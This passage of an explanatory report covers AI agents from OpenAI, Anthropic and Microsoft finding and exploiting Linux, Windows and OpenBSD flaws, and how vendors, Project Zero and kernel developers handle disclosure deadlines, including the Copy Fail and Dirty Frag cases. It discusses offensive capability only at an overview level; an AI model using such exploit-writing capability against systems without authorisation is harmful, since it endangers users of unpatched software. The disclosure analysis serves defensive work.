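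OpenAI also valued the 948 exploits at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, based on prizes of $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking competitions have paid for a Linux root exploit. This valuation isn't very useful, because competitions pay those prizes for only a few exploits and none has budgeted for 948.

Google's kernelCTF programme pays researchers for breaking into a hardened version of the Linux kernel that has less code exposed to attack. On an adapted copy of kernelCTF, OpenAI's agents produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. That is close to the 26 confirmed zero-day root exploits that Google had accepted from all kernelCTF entrants in 2026, although Google had not accepted OpenAI's 21 and might not have accepted them all.

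### Mythos Preview and the OpenBSD flaw

Anthropic got its results in April 2026 with a much simpler arrangement. It put the program and its source code in an isolated container, started one agent running Mythos Preview, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed at mistakes and ran the program to test its guesses. It then either reported no flaw or wrote a report with a working demonstration. Anthropic gave any such report to a second agent and asked it to confirm that the finding was real and interesting. This last step removes flaws that are real but would affect hardly anyone. However, the second agent is a copy of the same model, so it may share the first agent's blind spots.

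This set-up uncovered the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The flaw was in code for acknowledging network traffic, which OpenBSD's developers added in 1998, and it let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP. Two small mistakes combined to cause it, and the first was normally harmless alone, so reviewers looking for a single obvious error had little to notice.

The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000, or at most $20 a run on average. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The same runs produced several dozen other findings, so a fairer estimate is several hundred dollars per finding. That figure still isn't comparable to OpenAI's $1,280, because the OpenBSD flaw crashes a machine, while each of OpenAI's 948 gives an attacker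 control of one.

Anthropic also hired security contractors to check reports before sending them to maintainers. In 198 reports, the contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. The company reasoned that if this held for its remaining findings, it had found over a thousand more critical flaws. But its policy was to send the most severe findings to human reviewers first, and agreement on those doesn't show how well the model rates moderate ones. If the contractors saw the model's rating first, that would also have raised the agreement. At the time, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so outsiders could examine very few of them.

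Anthropic tried to make up for this by publishing fingerprints of some secret reports. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a document, and even a small change to the document gives a different code. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check that it matches its fingerprint. A match proves that the company had written the report by April, but people can't judge whether the report is correct until they read it.

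In a repeated test on flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, while the previous model, Opus 4.6, did so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, other developers should expect the same result as their models get better at ordinary programming, whether or not they want it. Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model in the evening to find remote code execution flaws and had a complete exploit the next morning.

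### MDASH and its hundred agents

Microsoft's MDASH (multi-model agentic scanning harness) takes almost the opposite approach to Anthropic's single paragraph, dividing the work among more than 100 specialised agents. Some study the code and its past changes to map where an attacker could get in. Others, called auditors, propose flaws. Debaters then argue for and against each proposal, considering whether an attacker could reach and exploit the code. The system merges duplicate findings, and a last group of agents tries to prove each flaw by triggering it.

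The agents use several language models. One of the strongest does the heavy reasoning, cheaper ones handle the large volume of debate, and a second strong model provides an independent assessment. If a debater using a different model fails to refute an auditor's claim, the system assigns the claim higher confidence. This is a better check than having a model review its own work, but the models' training data includes much of the same public text, so their errors are probably not fully independent.

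A Windows flaw found by MDASH shows why several agents might help. Two parts of a program each freed the same piece of memory, because each was written as if it owned that memory. The mistake involved six source files and wasn't visible in any one of them. The best clue was code elsewhere in the program that handled the same job correctly. An agent that starts by reading one file at a time, as Anthropic's usually do, would have to search for that code to make the comparison.

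Microsoft's specialists can also add knowledge that models lack. Its engineers wrote an extension for the Windows component that manages log files, so that the proving agents could construct valid files to test their theories. The agents then found 96% of the 28 flaws that Microsoft had confirmed in that component over five years, and all seven in the Windows networking code. Microsoft warns that such results don't predict how many undiscovered flaws the system will catch. The company also designed its agents by studying past CVEs and their patches, so the test was easier than it looks if those included the 35 old flaws.

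Microsoft avoided that problem by testing MDASH on an unpublished practice driver that the company uses in job interviews. MDASH found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in the driver and raised no false alarms, but the driver is small and tidy compared with Windows. MDASH also scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 known flaws, about five points ahead of the next entry. CyberGym gives the system the source code and a description of the flaw, so it tests reproducing flaws much more than finding them.

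The Windows results give little indication of how often MDASH is wrong in real use. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* noted that Microsoft did not say how many suspected flaws it started with to arrive at its 16 CVEs. Pavan Davuluri, who runs the Windows division, said in PC Gamer's *More Windows security updates to come as Microsoft leverages AI vulnerability detection* that candidates go through the debate between models and then a separate proving system built for Windows, and only the most certain reach the engineers. The Windows security team, quoted in Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026), says the system lets it search at a depth and scale it could not manage before. Microsoft does not present the system as a replacement for the team.

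### Why the Linux yields differ so much

Microsoft then tried MDASH on Linux. A scan of parts of the kernel between late May and mid-June 2026 produced 26,502 raw findings, according to NewsBreak's *Microsoft Systems Down, Shares Fall After Hours, Planes Grounded*. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) says that the FORGE Lab, the Microsoft research group that ran the trial, sent 59 reports to the kernel's developers, resulting in 33 CVEs and 38 merged fixes. The researchers demonstrated root access with eight of the flaws.

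MDASH produced one report for every 449 raw findings. OpenAI got one distinct root flaw for every 2.4 suspected ones, a rate about 185 times as high. The two companies counted different things as both initial findings and final results, so the gap surely doesn't mean that MDASH was 185 times worse at finding flaws.

A raw finding in MDASH is anything an auditor flags before the debate, merging and proof stages. Flagging generously makes sense if those stages will reject most findings. OpenAI's 2,308 suspected flaws look more like conclusions that agents had already thought through, since three-quarters of them reproduced.

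OpenAI's final count was of exploits that worked in its own laboratory, while Microsoft's was of reports it had sent to others. Counting merged fixes for both narrows the gap. Microsoft had 38, or 0.14% of its raw findings. At the end of OpenAI's ten days, the main kernel code had fixes for 61 of OpenAI's suspected flaws, or 2.6%. OpenAI's rate is then about 18 times as high. This comparison is still rough, because Microsoft had several months to get its fixes accepted and others had already found and fixed some of the flaws on OpenAI's list.

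Timing also matters, because Microsoft scanned in late spring and OpenAI in October, and OpenAI's own yield rose more than fivefold between July and October. The extension for Windows log files would not have helped on Linux. The other 26,443 raw findings were not necessarily false, since some were surely duplicates or harmless bugs, and people may never have examined others closely. OpenAI's team, quoted in NewsBreak's *Prototype Finds Linux Kernel Flaws at Scale*, also named prioritisation and validation as the remaining bottlenecks.

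Microsoft concludes that the system around the model matters most and that the model is only one input. Its best evidence is its CyberGym score, which it achieved with publicly available models. Anthropic's results suggest that the model matters more, since a single paragraph of instructions was enough once the model was good. OpenAI's rise from 166 flaws to 948 also seems hard to explain without a better model. Both views are probably right to a degree, but they match the companies' commercial interests, since Microsoft was offering MDASH to selected customers and Anthropic and OpenAI sell models.

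### How far to trust the counts

All of these headline figures come from companies testing their own products. TechRadar wrote that OpenAI's post read like "guerilla marketing" for a model the company had not yet released or named. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the run with that model. OpenAI showed its new exploitation techniques to outside kernel specialists, who had not seen them before, but kept the details private for safety.

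Linux maintainers provide the closest thing to an independent test, because they owe nothing to these companies and have to decide whether each report is worth a fix. Their experience is mixed. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer, said in March 2026 that the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier, and that most were solid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Jakub Kicinski, who looks after the networking code, estimated in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* that between a third and a half of 648 networking patches in one release cycle were low-priority work driven by AI. Maintainers also receive invented findings.

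These accounts are consistent if AI tools mostly find real mistakes but many of those mistakes are minor. However, the accounts cover everyone's AI reports, including those from people who never checked the model's output, so they may understate the quality of reports from companies that reproduce every flaw before reporting it. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI tools had "almost certainly" increased the discovery of zero-days, according to Enter.co. That judgment supports the trend but not any one company's total.

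The totals also depend on what counts as one flaw. Microsoft merges findings that the same patch would fix, and OpenAI wrote a patch for each of its 948. Counting by patch is sensible because maintainers have to deal with patches, but the count then depends on how people write them. If ten drivers contain the same copied mistake, one engineer might fix all ten in a single patch and count one flaw, while another might send ten patches and count ten. A change to shared code could also remove a whole family of exploits that had looked unrelated. OpenAI's total could therefore be much higher or lower without anyone having made an error.

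The largest results come from Linux, where anyone can read the source code. An outsider searching Windows or the closed parts of iOS has only the compiled program, which lacks most of the programmers' names and comments. AI models can still search such programs. Anthropic used Mythos Preview on closed software, on machines cut off from the internet, and Davuluri says Microsoft's own scanner examines compiled Windows programs. But the models have had less chance to learn Windows's internal conventions, because Microsoft's private code was not in their training data. An outsider would probably pay more per flaw on Windows or iOS than OpenAI paid on Linux, though the Linux results are not a reliable basis for estimating how much more.

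## How AI laboratories and other outsiders report what they find

OpenAI and Anthropic found most of these flaws in software that belongs to someone else, so they depend on the vendor or the project's maintainers to fix them. An outsider who finds a flaw can tell the vendor, publish it, sell it or keep quiet. Most researchers who want the flaw fixed tell the vendor first.

### Silence in exchange for speed

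In coordinated disclosure, the finder keeps a flaw secret and expects the vendor to fix it quickly in return. If the secrecy has no time limit, the vendor has little reason to hurry, because customers can't complain about a flaw they have never heard of and the engineers who would fix it have other work. Many finders therefore set a deadline and publish on that day whether or not a patch is ready. Google Project Zero (2019) states the deadline in its first report to the vendor.

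Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2010), of Google's security team, described a rival approach called full disclosure, in which the researcher gives everyone the details at once, including the vendor. Its supporters point out that attackers may already know about the flaw, and that users who are told can protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature. They also doubt that vendors act without publicity. Schneier argued in a 2007 essay that insecure software mostly harms its users rather than the companies that sell it, so companies tend to treat a flaw as a public relations problem.

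The usual reply is that few users can do much with the details. A doctor's practice is unlikely to reconfigure its computers because of a post on a security mailing list, but an attacker who would never have found the flaw can start using it the same day. This reply is weaker the more attackers already know about the flaw. The Linux maintainers now assume that attackers already know about flaws found by AI, so they refuse embargoes for such reports.

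### How long vendors get

By default, CERT/CC discloses a flaw 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. From 2021 to November 2026, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. If the patch came out in time, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install it. A vendor that needed slightly longer could ask for a 14-day grace period.

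On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would replace this with a single number of days, counted from the report. The table gives the day the details become public under each rule.

| Vendor releases the patch on | Old rule (90+30) | 90 days (now) | 60 days (from 2 February 2027) | 30 days (from 3 January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
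| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

At first, the new rule is stricter only for some vendors. If a vendor patches a flaw on day 47, the details now come out 43 days later, compared with 30 under the old rule. But if a vendor still needs 83 days to patch a flaw in 2028, the flaw will be public for 53 days before the patch.

Project Zero stopped waiting 30 days after a patch to publish a flaw's details because attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once. The details were no longer really secret, and the delay gave users false reassurance. The number of flaws was another reason. Silvanovich says the team finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the old rule, the team had to agree with the vendor on whether each flaw was fixed, sometimes after several rounds of messages. A flat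 date needs no negotiation, and both sides can automate it.

Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate cut to its disclosure deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also feared that engineers would fix a minor flaw with a deadline before a worse one that had no deadline, and that some vendors would stop trying if they could not meet the deadline. Project Zero is therefore shortening it in steps. It makes a few exceptions, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Flaws that attackers are already using have a shorter deadline of seven days.

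Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of making it, long before most fixes exist. Each announcement names the vendor, product, report date and deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that a fix often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may repair a driver, and the phone maker may then take months to include the repair. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these announcements, lists a deadline of 28 January 2027 for macOS reports made to Apple on 30 October 2026.

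Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) welcomed the added pressure on vendors but cautioned that Google is not a neutral finder because it competes with many of the companies on the list. The announcements may also help attackers more now than in 2025. A component's name was little help in finding a flaw then, but now someone with hundreds of AI agents can search the whole component.

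### A model of the best deadline

The economists Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled the choice of deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). A body such as CERT/CC sets the deadline, and the vendor then decides when to release the patch. In simplified form, the vendor tries to minimise

$$C(\tau) + \lambda\,L(\tau, T)$$

Here τ is the day the patch comes out and T is the deadline. C is the cost of making the patch, which is lower if the vendor has more time. L is what users lose to attacks, which grows each day without a patch and faster after the deadline, when every attacker can read about the flaw. λ is the share of those losses that the vendor bears through lost sales or a damaged reputation. The vendor typically patches later than would be best for society because its λ is less than 1, the value for society.

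Suppose that a secret flaw costs users $1,000 a day, a public one costs them $50,000 a day, and the vendor bears a tenth of either cost. If the flaw is published at the deadline, each day of delay costs the vendor $100 before the deadline and $5,000 after it, which gives the vendor a good reason to finish in time. But if the vendor is ten days late, users lose $500,000 over those days instead of $10,000. A shorter deadline therefore speeds up vendors that can work faster, but puts users at greater risk when the vendor can't.

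Now suppose AI lets more attackers find the flaw themselves, so that it costs users $20,000 a day even while it is secret. Silence then protects users much less than before, and a long embargo is harder to justify. Project Zero and Anthropic make essentially this argument for their shorter deadlines. But the deadline also matters less as a threat, because the vendor already bears a cost of $2,000 a day before it arrives.

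It is hard to tell from outside how much rediscovery has increased. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a higher rate but gives no figure. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that duplicate reports to its reward programme have reached 15 times their 2023 level. The total number of reports has presumably grown too, so the chance that two people find the same flaw may have risen far less. OpenAI described two individual cases, both flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif found one of them, a critical flaw, with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz, another security company, independently found both.

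### Anthropic's rules and its record

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the document behind each fingerprint within 135 days of reporting the flaw, a limit Anthropic set as 90 days plus 45. Anthropic has since expanded those fingerprints into a public ledger. Before Anthropic reports a flaw, the ledger shows only the fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds the severity when it sends the report, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. If it withdraws an entry, the fingerprint stays on the list, so Anthropic can't quietly delete a finding that turned out to be wrong.

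Six outside security firms now reproduce Anthropic's findings and write the reports. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software, according to the company's dashboard. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 of these confirmed flaws, plus 3,225 that the firms had not checked, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws sent to them, about one in eight.

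The 629 patched flaws are 1.7% of everything the models had flagged, up from under 1% in April, though some of those flags will turn out to be false. The 94.2% figure is also generous, because it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure.

Anthropic has been less strict about its deadlines than the policy suggests. A few weeks after the dashboard opened, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had not published by the 90-day deadline, with 168 more due within a month. In November Anthropic was still holding serious reports more than 90 days old, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days, until mid-December. As Help Net Security observed in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), these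 flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. Publishing them on time might have hurt users, but maintainers who have seen a deadline pass without consequences have less reason to take the next one seriously.

OpenAI does not set a date for publishing the flaws it reports. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) keeps reports private by default, and the company usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It reserves the right to publish if attackers are using the flaw, or if the vendor does not respond or has not acted with appropriate diligence.

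| | Anthropic, reports sent in 2026 | Anthropic, reports sent from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days | No fixed date |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days | No fixed date |
| Flaws under attack | 7 days | 7 days | May publish, no fixed date |
| Wait between patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days | Not set |
| No reply from the maintainer | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days | May publish or tell a government agency |

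Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is. The policy is unclear about when Anthropic will publish details. Anthropic aims to share them at the deadline or when the patch comes out, whichever is first, but also to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Presumably it means to publish a short notice first and the full account later. VulnCheck had complained of contradictory wording in the earlier version. The new deadlines exclude AI findings that no person has reviewed, and Help Net Security notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those.

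OpenAI introduced its disclosure policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), where it said it expected coordinated disclosure to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. A security engineer reviews each report that an automated system produces. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software and, if so, alerts its own teams. This is sensible, but it lets the laboratory that found the flaw protect itself before almost anyone else. The policy is more lenient towards vendors than Anthropic's, but it sets no date by which users will learn of a flaw that a vendor is neglecting.

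### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic began giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than putting it on general sale, so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* put the membership at around 50 major organisations. CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* named Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple among them, so the owners of Windows, macOS and iOS had early access to the model.

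By the latest count, members had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* in October. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had found 5,500 more. Over 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical. The count does not show how many flaws the members have fixed.

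The number is also hard to reconcile with public records. ITPro cites VulnCheck's figure of 100,000 flaws discovered in all of 2026, fewer than Glasswing's members reported for four months. Many of the members' flaws were probably in private software that never gets a CVE, or are still secret. Anthropic's figure comes from a survey of a limited number of members, and the company believes the true total is at least five times as high. Outsiders can check very little of this. The ledger helps with the flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects, but not with those that a bank or a cloud company finds in its own systems.

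Critics also objected that the programme favoured large firms. At first, members' agreements kept their findings confidential, which left smaller organisations exposed to flaws the members already knew about. Anthropic replied that the members had asked for confidentiality because they feared becoming targets. In May it told them they could generally share findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure.

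The objection is weaker for vendors than for other members. If Apple fixes a flaw in iOS, everyone with an up-to-date iPhone benefits, whereas a bank that uses the model to fix its own systems does nothing for a smaller bank. Anthropic has since widened access, merging Glasswing in October into a larger programme that takes applications from security teams, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Existing Glasswing members move into the tier with the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic and the US government vet each of them together. The government has also imposed its own limits on such models.

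Mythos had only a short head start over other developers' models. By June OpenAI had GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'* described as comparable to Mythos. OpenAI also restricted access to its model, so the wider public, including most criminals, did not get it then.

### Patch the Planet

OpenAI's programme for open-source software, Patch the Planet, provides security engineers as well as a model. The engineers, from OpenAI and partners such as Trail of Bits, help maintainers with work ranging from checking suspected flaws to improving a project's automatic tests. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) reports that the programme launched in June as part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity effort. The programming languages Python and Go take part. So does cURL, a widely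 used tool for transferring data, although its founder, Daniel Stenberg, is among the best-known critics of the flood of AI reports.

Even with help from a coalition of companies, the work on the PHP flaws took about two months. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections before the announcement. Under a strict 30-day deadline, the details would have come out halfway through. Anthropic's exceptions for complex fixes might cover such a case, but from 2028 Project Zero's rule generally would not.

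### One finder, thousands of reports

Arora and colleagues modelled one flaw at a time. A vendor with a thousand reports has to queue them, so whether it meets the deadline depends on the length of the queue as much as on its effort. Suppose a vendor can fix five flaws a day and a finder reports 1,000 at once. With a 90-day deadline, the vendor fixes 450 and the finder publishes the other 550 unfixed. With a 30-day deadline, the vendor fixes 150 and 850 become public.

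Even the largest companies would struggle to fix thousands of flaws reported at once. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed about 570 flaws in July, 620 in August and a record 972 in September. If one finder sent it 3,000 Windows reports at once, Microsoft would need more than three months at its record pace and could fix nothing else meanwhile. A vendor can speed up by hiring people or using AI to write and test patches, and one patch sometimes closes several flaws. But if reports keep arriving faster than the vendor can fix the flaws, the backlog will grow until every fix misses its deadline, however long that deadline is.

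A finder can threaten to publish a single flaw if the vendor misses the deadline for fixing it, but the same threat is hard to believe for thousands of flaws. Publishing 2,000 unfixed Windows flaws would be reckless, and the vendor knows the finder is aware of that. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted by ITPro, warned that under shorter deadlines maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". This would probably affect volunteer projects, which can't hire more staff to meet a deadline.

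Finders can instead slow their reporting. Anthropic agrees on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch, though it exempts flaws that attackers are already using. Some recipients prefer to get all the reports at once. Before reporting the first Firefox flaw that Claude found, three Anthropic researchers checked it, and in that time Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each one. Mozilla has its own engineers to sort reports, which most open-source projects lack. Apple, by contrast, has capped the number of reports it accepts.

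Slower reporting carries a risk that deadlines don't limit, because the clock starts only when the finder sends the report. By November, the firms that check Anthropic's findings had confirmed about 4,100 flaws that Anthropic had not yet passed on, though some of these duplicate earlier reports. Anthropic says limited capacity is holding many of them back. An attacker can rediscover a flaw as easily while it waits at Anthropic as while it waits at the vendor. The ledger partly addresses this by giving the discovery date once Anthropic has sent a report, so when the details come out, anyone can work out how much of the delay was Anthropic's.

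## How the Linux kernel handles security reports

The deadlines that Anthropic and Project Zero set matter less for the Linux kernel than for most software, because its developers want fixes out quickly anyway. They normally keep a finished fix secret for no more than seven days, and they no longer keep a fix secret at all if someone found the flaw with AI. But publishing a fix protects few people by itself, because most Linux users get their kernel from a distribution such as Ubuntu or Debian. The kernel's developers don't warn distributions about urgent fixes.

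### From a report to a repaired machine

Each kernel subsystem, such as networking or memory management, has maintainers who review changes to its code. According to the Linux kernel documentation, anyone who finds a security flaw should report it directly to the maintainers of the affected code. Members of the private security list help check the report, find the right maintainer if the finder can't, and support small teams that have never handled a flaw before.

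This spreads sensitive information more widely than most companies would allow. Emily Shepherd proposed on the public oss-security mailing list that every report go to the security team alone. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), one of the kernel's most senior developers, rejected the idea in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*. He said that a tiny group would then have to do all the work, and that the people who know the code are the ones who can fix it quickly.

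A report must name the exact kernel version, describe the problem and include a reproducer. According to the documentation, a bug nobody can reproduce is not exploitable, and so is not a security bug. This rule saves time, but it is too strict for flaws that depend on rare timing.

Once the maintainers accept a fix, it goes into the main kernel code, which Torvalds manages. Developers then backport it, which means copying it into older versions that still get support. This can be difficult if the surrounding code has changed. Each distribution adds its own changes to one of these versions, then builds the kernel, tests it and sends it to users.

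Finders can ask the kernel's developers to hold back a finished fix for seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The developers agree only if somebody needs the time to test the fix and coordinate a large rollout. Finders can also warn distributions through a private mailing list, linux-distros. Its secrecy period starts with the first message, whether or not a fix exists, and lasts at most 14 days. A flaw reported there too early could become public before anyone has fixed it, so the documentation tells finders to wait until the maintainers have accepted a fix. Shepherd called the wording of this advice off-putting. Kroah-Hartman replied that this was intentional, because contacting linux-distros "only causes more problems than it is worth".

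The security team does not warn distributions itself. In *CVE-2026-31431*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) said that legal and government agencies, which he did not name, let the team operate only if it notifies nobody ahead of time, since otherwise it would have to tell everyone about everything. So only the finder can warn distributions early, but Kroah-Hartman said that the huge majority of finders are happy once the bug is fixed and do nothing more.

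### "Bugs are bugs"

Many kernel developers have long believed that security flaws deserve no special treatment. In May 2026, Torvalds wrote that "bugs are bugs" and that keeping them private only makes them harder to deal with. Tarreau (2026) quotes his message in *Documentation*, a mailing list exchange about the reporting rules.

The practical argument is that a kernel bug often looks harmless when someone fixes it, and its use to an attacker becomes clear only later. If developers can't reliably pick out the dangerous bugs, the safest course is to fix them all and have everyone install every fix. Kroah-Hartman says the project has told users for decades to update to the latest release. That is much harder for a bank that has tested its software on one kernel and wants to keep it for years than for a programmer with a laptop. Distributions serve customers like the bank by choosing fixes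 for an older kernel, and to choose well they need to know which fixes matter most.

CVE numbers do little to show which Linux kernel bugs are vulnerabilities. Since 2024 the kernel project has been a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that can issue CVE numbers for its own software. According to a post by Canonical, the company that makes Ubuntu, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026), the kernel's developers argue that almost any bug affecting a running system could be a vulnerability, and they have given numbers to thousands. Will Dormann, a security researcher who posts as wdormann, says the developers don't consider it worth their time to decide which bugs are vulnerabilities, so everything gets a CVE.

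The volunteers who issue CVE numbers are separate from the security team, and Kroah-Hartman says the two groups don't confer about individual flaws. The volunteers usually issue a number about a month after the fix reaches a public release. The description published with it is the programmer's note on the change, which may cover how the code now works but not what an attacker could have done before.

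The number of CVEs per release began to climb steeply with version 7.0, jumped to around 1,000, and then passed 1,500 in version 7.2, according to Kroah-Hartman's figures in TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). In July the project published 442 CVEs in three days, according to Risky Business' *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in*. Most were low in severity. AI probably found many of them, but nobody confirmed this.

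Sultan's review counted 481 kernel CVEs in July, so more than nine-tenths seem to have arrived in that three-day burst of 442. The burst probably reflects the numbering schedule more than a sudden wave of discoveries. Torvalds released the fourth test version of Linux 7.1 in mid-May, which points to a finished release in June, and the CVE numbers would have followed about a month later. A distribution could not assume that any of the 442 flaws were new.

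### Copy Fail

A serious flaw can easily get lost in such a list. Techzine reports that Theori's AI tool, Xint Code, found Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) after scanning the kernel's encryption code for about an hour. The flaw let an ordinary user gain root access by changing the copy of a trusted program that the kernel holds in memory. The security company Field Effect points out that the file on disk stays the same, so tools that check files for tampering don't detect the change.

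| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports the flaw privately | 0 |
| 27 March | A message on a public kernel list mentions the effect on files in memory | 4 |
| 1 April | The fix enters the main kernel code | 9 |
| 22 April | The CVE team issues a number | 30 |
| 25 April | The CVE team scores the flaw 7.8 out of 10 | 33 |
| 29 April | Theori publishes the flaw and a working exploit | 37 |
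| 3 May | Canonical starts an expedited security cycle for Ubuntu | 41 |

The kernel's developers fixed the flaw in nine days, which is fast. Over the next 28 days, the distributions received nothing that distinguished this fix from the others. The kernel's security team had known from the start how serious the flaw was. *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (James, 2026) quotes a member of the Xint team who said that the report came with a fully working exploit. James, a developer of the Gentoo distribution, also found the public message of 27 March. Yet the CVE description covered only how the code now copies its data, and the notes behind the score covered forged or decrypted data but did not mention that an ordinary user could become root.

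The score did not help much either. The CVE team scored 168 flaws that Saturday, from 7.1 to 9.8, and Copy Fail's 7.8 was near the bottom of the range. Solar Designer, who helps run the distributions' list, called this "usual noise" and asked for a private warning about a week before such flaws become public. Kroah-Hartman refused, and asked whether distributions were also ignoring the flaw scored 9.8. He has a point, because a distribution that quickly installed all 168 fixes would have been safe. But one that started with the highest scores would have reached Copy Fail late.

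James also asked whether the CVE team reads public mailing lists. Kroah-Hartman said it doesn't, and that reports of users gaining extra permissions arrive "all the time". He thought this one was special because Theori published its exploit to show off its tool. When Shepherd asked whether Theori had given the team an exploit, Kroah-Hartman said he did not remember, because the report had come in months earlier and hundreds, if not thousands, of reports had followed. It had actually come in six weeks earlier. At Tarreau's rate of five to ten a day, the team would have received between 210 and 420 reports since then. Forgetting one is understandable at that volume, but the volume is also a reason to record which reports came with working exploits.

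The age of a distribution's kernel largely determined whether it had a fix ready on 29 April. Determinate Systems' *CVE-2026-31431 (CVSS3 7.8 High) "Copy Fail"* (2026), a status notice from a software packaging company, lists versions 6.18.24, 6.19.12 and 7.0 onwards as free of the flaw. The company had to add the fix to version 6.12.81 itself. A distribution that stays close to the newest releases could therefore have had the fix without its maintainers knowing what it was for. *Severe Linux Copy Fail security flaw uncovered using AI scanning help* (Bonifield, 2026) names Arch Linux and Fedora among the distributions that had patches or workarounds early.

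Debian and Ubuntu had no fixes ready when the exploit came out. A member of Debian's security team, posting as corsac, wrote that the team learned of the flaw "like everyone else" and would have liked a warning, and perhaps help with backporting. Canonical's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) shows that work on Ubuntu's expedited release started four days after the exploit came out.

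Theori deserves part of the blame. It could have written to linux-distros after the maintainers accepted the fix, which would have given distributions up to two weeks to prepare. Its team said it had since learned that the kernel's developers don't pass such details on to distributions. Copy Fail is now on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to CVEFeed (2026).

### Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

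Hyunwoo Kim, who found the two related flaws called Dirty Frag, reported them to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the public networking list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). On 7 May Kim gave the distributions the details and the exploit through the linux-distros list, with publication planned for 12 May. Later that day somebody else published an exploit for one of the flaws. Kim then published everything, with the distributions' agreement, although the other flaw still had no patch.

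The exploit's developer, who uses the name SiCk, had never seen Kim's work, according to a message from SiCk that James (2026) quotes in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, although the exploit looked like a leak from the private list. The fix had entered the public networking code on 5 May. Brad Spengler, a security researcher, said publicly that it looked like another Copy Fail, and SiCk read the change and worked out the exploit from it in two days at most. SiCk doesn't mention using AI, so a skilled person may not need it to work this fast.

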